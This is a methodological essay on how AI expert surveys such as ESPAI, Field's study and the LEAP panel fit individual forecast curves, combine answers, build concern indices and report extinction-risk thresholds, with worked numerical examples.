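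Some answers contain too little information to determine a curve. In Adamczewski's table of percentiles, at least 15% of those who answered the FAOL question in the fixed-years format gave it a 0% chance even within 50 years. Any curve that stays close to zero until then fits these answers almost perfectly, whether it reaches 50% in year 80 or year 8,000. Which curve the software finds may depend on its starting values.

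These participants make up about 7.5% of everyone who answered on FAOL. The combined FAOL forecast rises by only about half a percentage point a year in the decades before it reaches 50%, so in the extreme case the placement of these participants' curves could move the 50% date by ten years or more. This may explain the six-year gap between the FAOL date from Adamczewski's program and the published one. Comparing the two sets of fitted curves for these participants would test this explanation.

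Gamma curves also can't represent a chance that the milestone never arrives, because they always climb towards 100%. Medical statisticians have a similar problem with patients who are cured and never relapse. One of their solutions is to multiply the curve by a ceiling. With a ceiling of 70%, a survey participant's curve would never rise above 70%. But the ceiling is a third unknown, and three answers are often too few to estimate it well. For example, a gamma curve with a ceiling of 70% and one with no ceiling can both come within about 6 percentage points of answers such as 10%, 30% and 60%. To estimate the ceiling reliably, the survey would have to ask participants directly for the chance that the milestone never arrives.

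### Which misses count most

Since the curve will usually miss, the analyst needs a way to measure the size of a miss. ESPAI's analysts minimise the squared error, where *p* is the participant's probability and *q* is the probability on the curve:

squared error = Σ (p − q)²

With this measure, a gap of 5 percentage points counts the same near 50% as it does near 99%, which Adamczewski considers inappropriate. In one of his examples, the fitted curve matched two of a respondent's three points exactly, but it put the chance within 150 years at 99.98% when the respondent had said 90%. The respondent's odds were 9 to 1, and the curve's were roughly 7,000 to 1 (the 99.98% is rounded down), which is 777 times as high.

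He recommends the log loss instead:

log loss = −Σ [p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

The curve that gives 99.98% and one that gives 80% are both about 10 points from the respondent's 90%, so both have a squared error of about 0.01. Log loss is lowest when the curve gives exactly 90%. It is 0.04 above that minimum at 80% and 0.53 above it at 99.98%. Minimising log loss therefore keeps the fitted curve away from near-certainty when the respondent expressed real doubt.

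The argument is sound if the aim is to represent each person's beliefs, but squared error has some merit for the published forecast. ESPAI's analysts then average the probabilities for each year, and in an average of 1,714 curves, a 10-point miss on one curve shifts the result by the same tiny amount wherever on the scale it occurs.

Adamczewski informally estimates that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. In the bad fits he examined in the fixed-probabilities format, the worst miss was always at the 10% or 90% point, never the 50%. Switching to log loss fixes these fits but hardly changes the combined forecast.

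### Curves that pass through every point

Adamczewski prefers to replace the gamma distribution with "flexible" curves, which pass exactly through all three points, stay smooth in between, and can have an upper or lower limit. They are made by interpolation, which means drawing a curve through given points, but he keeps the details proprietary. His program gets the curves from a paid service called MakeDistribution. He has published the fitted curves for the 2023 survey, so anyone can reproduce his results without paying, but analyzing new answers would require the service or a different method.

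That is awkward for a survey series whose organisers want outsiders to check their work. Outsiders most need to check how the curve continues after the last point, because the answers don't constrain it there. A simple published rule, such as straight lines between the points and a stated formula for later years, would be less elegant, but outsiders could inspect it.

The choice of curve makes little difference to the combined forecast. The forecast barely changed when Adamczewski replaced gamma curves with flexible ones, which he had developed himself, so he had no obvious motive to play down their importance. He also tried the Weibull distribution, which is set by two numbers like the gamma, and the generalised gamma, which is set by three but apparently still can't match every set of three points. Neither changed the forecast much, whichever measure of fit he used.

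He writes that he doesn't fully understand why so many poor fits have so little effect. It is probably partly because most gamma fits are acceptable and the bad ones are wrong at the ends. A check without fitted curves also suggests that the effect is small. In the fixed-years format, the average typed probability of HLMI was 34.7% for 20 years ahead and 54.6% for 40 years. A straight line between these averages crosses 50% after about 35 years, close to the 34 years from the gamma curves.

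FAOL is less reassuring because, in the same format, the average probability for the last date, 50 years ahead, was only 24.7%. That half's forecast beyond 50 years comes entirely from extending the curves, and this extension helps determine when the combined forecast reaches 50%. Several families of smooth curves give similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, but they all extend the answers in much the same way.

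### Four ways to combine forecasts

Suppose three respondents put the chance of some milestone by 2050 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The combined forecast depends heavily on the method. The mean is 35%, the median is 10%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 27%. To calculate the last figure, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), which gives 0.053, 0.111 and 9. The cube root of their product is 0.375, which converts back to a probability of 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%.

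The methods also differ in how they respond when the first respondent becomes more sceptical:

| Method | 5%, 10%, 90% | 0.01%, 10%, 90% | 0%, 10%, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 27% | 4% | 0% |

ESPAI's published forecasts use the *mean of probabilities*, calculated separately for each year. It equals the chance an outsider would assign if they adopted the forecast of one respondent picked at random. Everyone's answer counts, and disagreement makes the curve flatter and more uncertain. This method is reasonable if nobody knows which respondents to trust.

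The weakness of averaging is that a minority of participants can strongly affect either end of the curve. For HLMI within 10 years, the mean typed probability was 18.3% while the median was 10%, because some participants gave very high numbers. Those high numbers are why the combined forecast reaches 10% as early as 2027. Participants who think full automation is centuries away lower the average for later dates, which is why the combined forecast for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

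The *median* is much less sensitive to such minorities. Adamczewski chose it because taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. He suspects that this is a theorem but doesn't prove it. The main step in a proof is that anyone whose curve gives at least 50% by 2050 has a 50% date of 2050 or earlier. Both medians therefore divide the respondents at the same place, and the same reasoning works for any other year and probability as long as every curve keeps rising.

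No such luck with averages, because the codes for "never" make the mean of the years useless.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues were early users of median aggregation in their 2019 work on a survey of AI practitioners. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom gave all respondents the same probabilities, so they could take medians directly from the typed years. They summarised the results as a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

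When opinion is split into two camps, a few changed answers can move the median a long way. If 51 people give a milestone a 5% chance by some year and 49 give it 95%, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 switch to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean only moves from 49% to 51%. Adamczewski found such a split in the FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

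The *geometric mean of odds* gives answers close to 0% or 100% more influence than the arithmetic mean does. If someone has good evidence for answering 0.1% instead of 1%, the combined forecast should reflect that tenfold difference, which the arithmetic mean almost erases. But a single overconfident answer can also outweigh many careful ones. One answer of 0% makes the result 0% regardless of the other answers, unless someone else answers 100%, in which case the result is undefined.

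Many ESPAI participants typed 0% or 100%, and for most years many fitted curves are too close to 0% or 100% for a computer to distinguish them from those values. Computers store numbers near 0 much more precisely than numbers near 1, so an extremely low probability may stay above 0 while an equally extreme high one is rounded to exactly 1.

One fix is to limit extreme answers, for example by counting every answer below 1% as 1% and every answer above 99% as 99%. Adamczewski rejects this for a headline figure because the choice of limits greatly affects the result. He found that limits of roughly 10% and 90% reproduce the arithmetic mean. Using the mean is therefore similar to distrusting every answer outside that range, which is strange in a survey that asks half of its participants for their 10% and 90% dates.

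Zhang and colleagues took the *median of the gamma parameters*. They fitted a curve to each respondent, then built the combined curve from the median shape and the median scale. The result is a smooth gamma curve that a few wild fits can't distort. But a shape and a scale only make sense as a pair, and the two medians may come from different people. Take three respondents with these curves:

| | Shape | Scale | 50% date |
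|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 4 | 5 | 18 years |
| Respondent 2 | 1 | 40 | 28 years |
| Respondent 3 | 8 | 10 | 77 years |
| Combined from the medians | 4 | 10 | 37 years |

The middle respondent expects to wait 28 years, but the combined curve gives 37. The difference was evidently small in the 2019 data, where ESPAI's method gave nearly the same 50% date.

None of these methods is clearly best, and the choice matters less for the 50% date than for the rest of the curve. In all six cases that Adamczewski plots, the median gives later dates than the mean for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, which makes the group of respondents look more certain about the timing. When he uses medians and flexible curves for HLMI and FAOL separately, the 50% years are very similar to the published ones. Anyone quoting a 10% or 80% date should say how the analyst combined the forecasts.

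AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which announced Adamczewski's report, presents his changes as improvements. Adamczewski is more guarded, with very low confidence in the median, which affects the result a lot. He has high confidence in the flexible curves, but they hardly affect the result.

### Years or probabilities

The format of the question affects the forecast much more than the curve does. For HLMI, the combined forecast reaches 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities half and after 34 years in the fixed-years half. The typed answers also differ by a factor of two. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. In the fixed-years half, the median answers were 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years.

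The effect also appears in narrower questions. Half of the fixed-years participants gave machines at least a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities participants said the chance would reach 50% in 2043 or earlier.

Nobody knows why this happens. Asking for the year of a 90% chance implies that such a year exists, which may encourage participants to assume the milestone will eventually be reached. A cautious person asked for the probability in 10 years can simply type a small number. Some of the gap may also come from participants who divided 100% among the three periods.

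Grace and colleagues give the two halves equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate. They average probabilities instead of dates, so the combined forecast reaches 50% after 24 years rather than midway between 17 and 34. A straight line between the fixed-years half's average answers for 20 and 40 years puts that half at about 39% after 24 years, so the fixed-probabilities half must be at about 61% for the average to be 50%.

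Weighting the two formats equally is sensible when it is unclear which produces better forecasts, but the resulting date is a compromise between two sets of answers that disagree. If evidence favored one format, the published date could move by 7 years in one direction or 10 in the other, even if no participant changed their mind. AI Impacts has kept both formats in every round because early results showed that they produce different answers. Dropping one would have made the forecast look more reliable than it is.

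However, the format effect can't explain the change between 2022 and 2023. Even the half of the 2023 sample that gave later forecasts expected a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 sample.

### Tasks or occupations

In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for FAOL was 2116, 69 years after the 50% date for HLMI. Adamczewski argues that the two are different wordings of the same question and that analysts should pool the answers. His pooled forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

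He argues, partly on practical grounds, that readers will remember only one number and, given two, can pick the one that suits them. He looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found 7 that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Seven is a small sample, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. He also points out that the ESPAI team already pools the two date formats despite the large difference between them, so they can't object to pooling in principle.

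There are two objections to pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers. Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable, and only in the HLMI question are participants told to assume undisrupted science. A participant who fears a war or a collapse of research funding should set that fear aside for HLMI but can include it for FAOL, so pooling the answers mixes conditional and unconditional forecasts. Pooling the two date formats avoids these problems because both cover the same milestone under the same assumptions.

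The pooled date also depends on how the two questions are weighted. More than twice as many people answered on HLMI as on FAOL, so a simple pool would be 69% HLMI answers. Adamczewski redraws FAOL answers at random until both questions count equally. Both this method and counting every participant once seem fair, but counting every participant once would give an earlier date.

Another reason to keep the forecasts separate is that they can move differently over time. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Pooling them would probably have made researchers seem to be growing more cautious about automation and hidden that only one of the two questions produced the shift. On balance, it is better to publish both dates and always quote them together.

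The temptation to choose is worse when definitions are careless. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 69-year gap but defines HLMI as a machine that matches or beats a typical person in most professions. That is Müller and Bostrom's definition, and it is much easier to meet than ESPAI's, which requires machines to do "every task better and more cheaply".

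Adamczewski's advice on presentation is more convincing than his case for pooling. He recommends quoting two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, so that readers see a range of years and don't mistake the 50% date for a prediction. He also shades the middle half of individual forecasts on his charts. In the pooled data, the middle half of participants put the chance of full automation between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103.

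This band shows how much the answers differ, unlike the much narrower bootstrap interval on earlier charts, which shows how precisely the sample estimates the average. But the band overstates how much participants' beliefs differ. Two participants with identical beliefs could fall at opposite edges because one was asked about FAOL in the fixed-years format and the other about HLMI in the fixed-probabilities format. Separate bands for each question and format would distinguish differences in belief from the effects of question and format.

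Like ESPAI respondents, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel disagreed widely in their 2025 forecasts. The same review reports that a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it a 30% chance.

### The published dates

These are the years in which the main surveys' forecasts reach 50%:

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | How the analysts combined the answers |
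|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 | not asked | median of typed years |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | mean of gamma curves |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2060 | – | median of gamma parameters |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | mean of gamma curves |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | mean of gamma curves |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | not given in press coverage |

Only the ESPAI rows share a definition of HLMI. The other two surveys use less demanding definitions, so their dates should be earlier, all else equal. Müller and Bostrom's date is about two decades earlier than ESPAI's in 2016 and 2022, but the 2019 survey's date is almost the same as those two.

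The 2024 dates come from Portfolio's account of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For the 2022 survey, Portfolio's series gives the date from before the recalculation, 2059. The team may have used Adamczewski's program, which offers both the old and the new methods. A switch to medians and flexible curves would probably explain little of the five-year move in the HLMI date, since the two approaches gave very similar 50% years for the 2023 data. It could affect comparisons of the 10% or 80% dates more.

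The forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, a drop much larger than the eight years that passed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a suspected bias in which forecasters place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, although the evidence comes from a limited set of predictions. The last two ESPAI forecasts fall within that range, but the first two don't. A constant wait would also have moved the forecast date eight years later between 2016 and 2024, but it moved 19 years earlier. If the wait stays near 18 years in future rounds, the bias will seem more likely.

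### How far each choice moves the date

The technical choices in the fitting step, which take the most mathematics to explain, have the least influence on the 50% date. The wording of the question has the most:

| Choice | Comparison | Difference in the 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of fit | squared error or log loss | hardly any |
| Family of curves | gamma or flexible | hardly any |
| Code and data cleaning | 2022 HLMI forecast before and after revision | 1 year (2059 or 2060) |
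| Program | 2023 FAOL forecast from Adamczewski or Grace and colleagues | 6 years (2110 or 2116) |
| Way of combining | mean or median of probabilities | small at 50%, large at both ends of the curve |
| Date format | HLMI with fixed probabilities or fixed years | 17 years (2040 or 2057) |
| Pooling | published HLMI forecast, or HLMI and FAOL pooled with medians and flexible curves | 26 years (2047 or 2073) |
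| Milestone | HLMI or FAOL | 69 years (2047 or 2116) |

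## Building indices of risk and concern

An index combines several answers into one number, such as a score for how worried a researcher is about AI. It makes people, groups and years easier to compare, but people with very different views can get the same score. How often this happens depends on how the index is built.

### From ratings to a score

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to rate nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Field didn't combine the ratings into an index, but five of the statements would suit one that measures concern about losing control of AI. An invented participant might answer like this:

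| Statement | Rating | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 3 | 3 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 2 | 4 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1 | 5 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 4 | 4 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 5 | 5 |
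| **Average** | **3.0** | **4.2** |

An analyst would build the index in seven steps:

1. *Choose the items.* Field used the language model Claude to extract objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, then rewrote the top nine as statements. This keeps the items close to what researchers actually argue about.
2. *Align their direction.* Agreement with the first three statements indicates less concern, so the analyst subtracts those ratings from 6. Without this step, the worried participant in the table scores 3.0, which looks neutral. Some items have no clear direction. ESPAI asks whether AI systems in 2043 will be able to talk like a human expert on most topics, and a "yes" could come from an optimist or a pessimist. Such items don't belong in an index of concern.
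3. *Assign numbers.* Ratings from 1 to 5 treat every step on the scale as equal, although moving from "neutral" to "agree" may take more conviction than moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". Some of ESPAI's likelihood options come with ranges, such as 10–40% for "unlikely", so an analyst can use the midpoint. "Substantial concern" has no such range.
4. *Handle gaps.* If a participant skips one statement, the average of the other four is still comparable with other people's scores, whereas a sum would be too low. Analysts usually require answers to most of the items.
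5. *Weight the items.* Equal weights are the usual choice, and the analyst should justify any others before seeing the results.
6. *Combine them.* Most indices are sums or averages, in which a high rating on one item can cancel a low rating on another.
7. *Validate the result.* The analyst checks whether the index relates to other facts as it should. For example, people who work on AI safety should score higher than other researchers.

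Field's published averages allow a rough version of this last check. They give an index of 4.2 for safety researchers, 3.2 for academics and 3.1 for people in industry, which is the expected pattern. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also taken part in the same fellowship, and may have picked up similar views there.

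### One attitude or several concerns

The five statements plausibly reflect one underlying attitude. If someone becomes more worried about losing control of AI, their answers to all five should shift. The answers should therefore correlate, and a statement that doesn't correlate with the rest probably measures something else. Statisticians call an index of this kind *reflective*.

An index of ESPAI's eleven concern scenarios would instead be *formative*, meaning that it would add up separate concerns that need not predict one another. The scenarios include false information (such as deepfakes), engineered viruses and economic inequality. A researcher can worry a great deal about deepfakes and not at all about viruses without contradicting themselves.

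An analyst can drop one of several similar statements from a reflective index and lose only a little precision, but dropping engineered viruses from the sum of concerns changes what the sum measures, even if that item correlates with no other. Internal consistency, meaning how strongly the items correlate, is therefore a test of quality only for a reflective index. A formative index instead needs a good argument that the list covers the important concerns and that the weights make sense.

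Readers can calculate some formative indices from published percentages alone. Grace and colleagues report the share of participants who rated each scenario a "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The five highest shares are 86% for false information, 79% for manipulation of public opinion, 73% each for dangerous groups making powerful tools and for authoritarian control, and 71% for inequality. These add up to 382%, so participants rated an average of 3.8 of the five scenarios a substantial or extreme concern.

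### Cronbach's alpha

The usual measure of internal consistency is *Cronbach's alpha*:

alpha = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

Here *k* is the number of items. If the items move together, high ratings pile up in the same people's totals, and the totals vary much more than the separate items do. Suppose five participants rate three statements that the analyst has already aligned:

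| Participant | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **Variance** | **2.5** | **1.0** | **1.5** | **12.5** |

The item variances add up to 5.0, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 5.0 ÷ 12.5), or 0.90. Many researchers treat 0.7 as the minimum for comparing groups, though this is only a convention. If the analyst had forgotten to reverse item 3, its ratings would be 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the variance of the totals would fall to 2.5, and alpha would be −1.5. A negative alpha nearly always means that an item is scored in the wrong direction.

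A high alpha doesn't prove that the items measure one thing. Suppose a survey has six statements, three about job losses and three about loss of control. If the statements correlate at 0.8 within each topic and at 0 between topics, alpha for all six is still about 0.74. An analyst who relied on that figure would treat the average of two unrelated opinions as a reliable index. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so a long questionnaire can reach 0.7 with weakly related questions.

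### Factor analysis and the two worldviews

*Factor analysis* can reveal a case like this. It uses the correlations between all the items to estimate a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would produce those correlations. Each item has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the item follows that factor. Three of the six statements would have high loadings on one factor and the other three on a second, so the analyst would build two indices instead of one.

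Factor analysis needs a fairly large sample because it depends on many correlations at once. Common rules of thumb are five to ten participants per item and at least 200 or 300 in total, although around 100 can be enough if the items correlate strongly with their factors. With 111 participants, a measured correlation of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.42. With the 1,345 participants who rated ESPAI's concern scenarios, the interval would be about 0.20 to 0.30, so those ratings would suit factor analysis much better.

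Field sent 1,090 invitations, most of them to authors at the NeurIPS conference. 111 people responded, and 87 reached the final third of the survey. Field drew a network of five statements and respondents' preferred timing for advanced AI, linking any two that correlated at 0.25 or more with a p-value below 0.05. From this network and other correlations, Field concluded that experts form two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The study does not report an alpha or a factor analysis.

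The network is weak evidence for two clusters because Field chose these five statements for their strong correlations. The network omits the statement that some AIs may deserve moral consideration, which correlated little with the others. It also groups statements rather than people, and the same statements would still correlate if opinion ran smoothly from very relaxed to very worried, with most people in the middle.

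The published percentages also show that many experts don't fit into either group. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which Field counts as an "agent" belief, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, which is a "tool" belief. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100). The two beliefs are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention. To test for two groups, Field could calculate an index for each person and plot the scores, which should form two peaks if the groups exist.

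Field also suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. People more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to find catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may instead lead people to read about safety.

### Scoring the five outcomes

ESPAI and the 2019 survey both asked participants to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of machine intelligence. An analyst can turn the five percentages into an expected-value score by giving the outcomes values from +2 to −2:

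score = (2 × extremely good + 1 × on balance good + 0 × neutral − 1 × on balance bad − 2 × extremely bad) ÷ 100

Here are the scores for two new invented respondents and for the participant from the start:

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of a neutral outcome | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split between the extremes | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
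| Participant from the start | 20 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0.40 |

The first person expects machine intelligence to make little difference, and the second gives flourishing and catastrophe a 50% chance each. Both score zero, though they would probably disagree about almost every policy on AI. Adding a measure of spread, the standard deviation of the outcome values, distinguishes them. It is 0 for the first person and 2, the highest possible, for the second.

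The values assigned to the outcomes also affect the score. A scale from +2 to −2 makes human extinction only twice as bad as an outcome that is "on balance bad", and exactly as bad as rapid growth in human flourishing is good. Few people would defend either claim. If an extremely bad outcome counted as −10 instead of −2, the participant described at the start would score −0.40 instead of 0.40. Any value below −6 makes this person's score negative. The score therefore looks optimistic or pessimistic depending on how bad extinction is assumed to be, and the participant was never asked to judge that.

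Zhang and colleagues used the scale from +2 to −2 for the 373 people who answered the question in 2019. They report a score of 0.59, compared with 0.52 in 2016, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). They describe 0.59 as roughly midway between "more or less neutral" and "on balance good". That is its position on the scale, but respondents did not necessarily expect a mildly good outcome. A person who gives extremely good outcomes a 65% chance and extremely bad ones a 35% chance scores 0.60.

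It isn't clear whether 0.59 is a mean or a median, because the main text calls it the expected value and a figure caption calls it the median. The team's other figures don't settle the question. On average, respondents gave 18% to neutral outcomes, 16% to bad ones and 7% to extremely bad ones, which leaves 59% for the two good outcomes. A mean score of 0.59 would require that 59% to split into about 30% for extremely good and 29% for on balance good, which is plausible. Both statistics should be published, since a few very pessimistic respondents would lower the mean more than the median.

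The team also used the score to help predict when each person expected human-level machine intelligence. The score had almost no relationship with the expected date (a coefficient of −0.028, with a standard error of 0.123), so this sample provides no evidence that people who are optimistic about the outcome expect earlier dates.

### Net optimists

Grace and colleagues use a weighted score in a less risky way, to sort the bars in a chart. Each vertical bar represents one of 800 randomly chosen participants and is divided according to that person's five probabilities. The bars are sorted by a weighted sum that represents overall optimism. The caption doesn't give the weights, but they affect only the order of the bars. Someone certain of a neutral outcome and someone split between the extremes might have adjacent bars, but a reader could still see the difference.

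The team's other summary divides participants by whether they find good or bad outcomes more likely. By this measure, 68.3% are net optimists, meaning that their two good percentages add up to more than their two bad ones. The label doesn't reflect how good or bad the outcomes are. Someone who gives 51% to "on balance good" and 49% to "extremely bad" is a net optimist, although their expected-value score is −0.47.

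People like this are extreme cases, but concern is common among net optimists. Of this group, 48.4% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, which is 33% of the whole sample (0.683 × 0.484). Since 57.8% of all participants did so, net optimists make up more than half of them. Likewise, 58.6% of net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Dividing participants into "optimists" and "pessimists" in a headline would therefore separate people who share much of their uncertainty.

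### Shares above a threshold

Many of the best-known survey results are threshold measures, which give the share of respondents whose answers reach a certain level. For example, 86% rated false information a "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Such shares are easy to understand, and the analyst doesn't have to decide how many points "extreme" is worth.

Threshold shares also discard a lot of information. Suppose that 70% of participants rate one scenario "substantial" and nobody rates it "extreme", while another scenario gets 10% "substantial" and 60% "extreme". The share who rate the scenario at least "substantial" is 70% in both cases. More participants (86%) rate false information at least substantially concerning than any other scenario, but this doesn't show that they consider it the worst danger. Grace and colleagues add that participants may call a scenario concerning because it would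 be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that the answers don't show which.

Threshold shares are also easy to mislabel. In Field's survey, 21% of experts knew the concept of instrumental convergence "well" or "a fair amount". This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The abstract, however, reports that only 21% had heard of the concept. The actual share was at least 37%, because the paper also reports that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew at least a little about it.

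### Why 10% needs a precise label

Estimates of extinction risk cluster on round numbers. People type 5 or 10, seldom 7 or 12, so a threshold placed exactly on a popular answer can give two very different results. Suppose 100 people answer as follows:

| Estimate | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 14 | 8 | 18 | 17 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

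In this group, 46% see *at least* a 10% chance of extinction, but only 29% see *more than* a 10% chance, because 17 people typed exactly 10. Describing the 46% in a headline as seeing "more than a 10% chance" would overstate the true share by more than half.

ESPAI's published shares for 2023 all count people who gave a probability of at least 10%. They were 38% for extremely bad outcomes of machine intelligence and between 41% and 51% for the three extinction questions. The shares who gave more than 10% could be much lower, but readers can't work them out without the distribution of answers. A simple remedy is to set the threshold at a value few people give. In the invented group, "at least 7%" and "more than 7%" both give 46%.

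Rounding also makes the median slow to move, so an unchanged median is poor evidence that opinion hasn't changed. If 13 of the people in the invented group who answered 10% or more changed their answers to 0%, the share at or above 10% would fall from 46% to 33%, but the median would still be 5%. Similarly, in ESPAI's question about the five outcomes, the share who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%.

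A large difference between medians can also reflect a small difference in opinion. Grace and colleagues report a median extinction estimate of 10% among participants who took their undergraduate degree in Asia, and 5% among those from North America and Europe. People seem to use an informal scale on which 5% and 10% are neighbouring answers, so the median can double or halve when a few percent of a group change their minds.

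### Mean and median risk

The invented group has a mean of 14.7% and a median of 5%. ESPAI's 2023 answers on extinction show a similar gap, with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. In the invented group, the 13 people who answered 50% or 80% contribute 8 of the mean's 14.7 percentage points.

The median better describes a typical researcher, but the mean reflects high estimates that the median ignores, as in the forecasts for HLMI. The mean is also raised by people who answer 50% to say they don't know. Reporting only the mean, a 16% chance of extinction, misleads readers who take it for the typical view. Reporting only the median, 5%, hides a large minority with much higher estimates.

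The exact size of very small probabilities has little effect on the median or the mean. Grace suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% would be more accurate as tiny fractions of a percent. If every 1% in the invented group became 0.0001%, the median would stay the same and the mean would fall by 0.14 percentage points. The effect would be greater if a large share of the 5% and 10% answers also stood for tiny probabilities.

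### When example odds change the answer

Research by Ezra Karger and colleagues in 2023 gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. They asked college-educated members of the public about the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. According to Grace and colleagues, people who first saw example odds for unlikely events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in the ordinary way. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn an estimate of 5% into 1 in 20 million.

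One of the examples was a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. People who saw the examples also answered as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. Either change could lower the estimates. The examples remind people how rare many disasters are, while the "1 in X" format makes one in a million as easy to write as one in a hundred. Testing each change separately would show which one matters.

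Grace replies in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that this is unlikely to be a big problem for ESPAI. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many participants also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant to give tiny numbers. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable.

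These are good arguments against the idea that participants have a tiny number in mind and round it up. But people may have no definite number in mind until a survey asks for one, and may then build an estimate from whatever information is available, including the examples and the format of the answer box. In that case, 5% is a sincere answer, but a different questionnaire might have changed it. The large effects of question format on ESPAI's forecast dates suggest that AI researchers are susceptible to this too.

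Grace's final argument is that people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher estimates than people who have thought little. The first group has probably come across other unlikely risks while thinking about the topic, but this doesn't seem to have led them to tiny estimates. The medians for the extinction questions were 9% and 5%, respectively. This is useful evidence, but as the preprint notes, people may think more about the topic because they are already worried. The preprint also cites the table with the apparently swapped percentages, and once these are corrected, the table supports the argument much less strongly.

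An experiment would be more convincing than any of these arguments. In its next round, ESPAI could show example odds to a few hundred randomly chosen participants and ask another few hundred for answers in the form "1 in X". If the medians stayed near 5%, the result from the public would matter much less for researchers. If they fell below 0.1%, analysts could still compare groups and years that used the same format, but the 5% would be weak evidence about the size of the risk.

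### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

A summary number can be misleading even when every answer is valid. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's scenario question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The institute's report first presented the average forecast for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress.

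The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that the report had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is it that progress will be rapid? The main text reported the answers this way.
- How likely is it that the panel will choose "rapid"? A footnote described the question this way.
- What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"? This is what the survey asked.

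Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%. This is much higher than 23% because she thinks progress probably won't be rapid, and the panel could then choose "rapid" by mistake.

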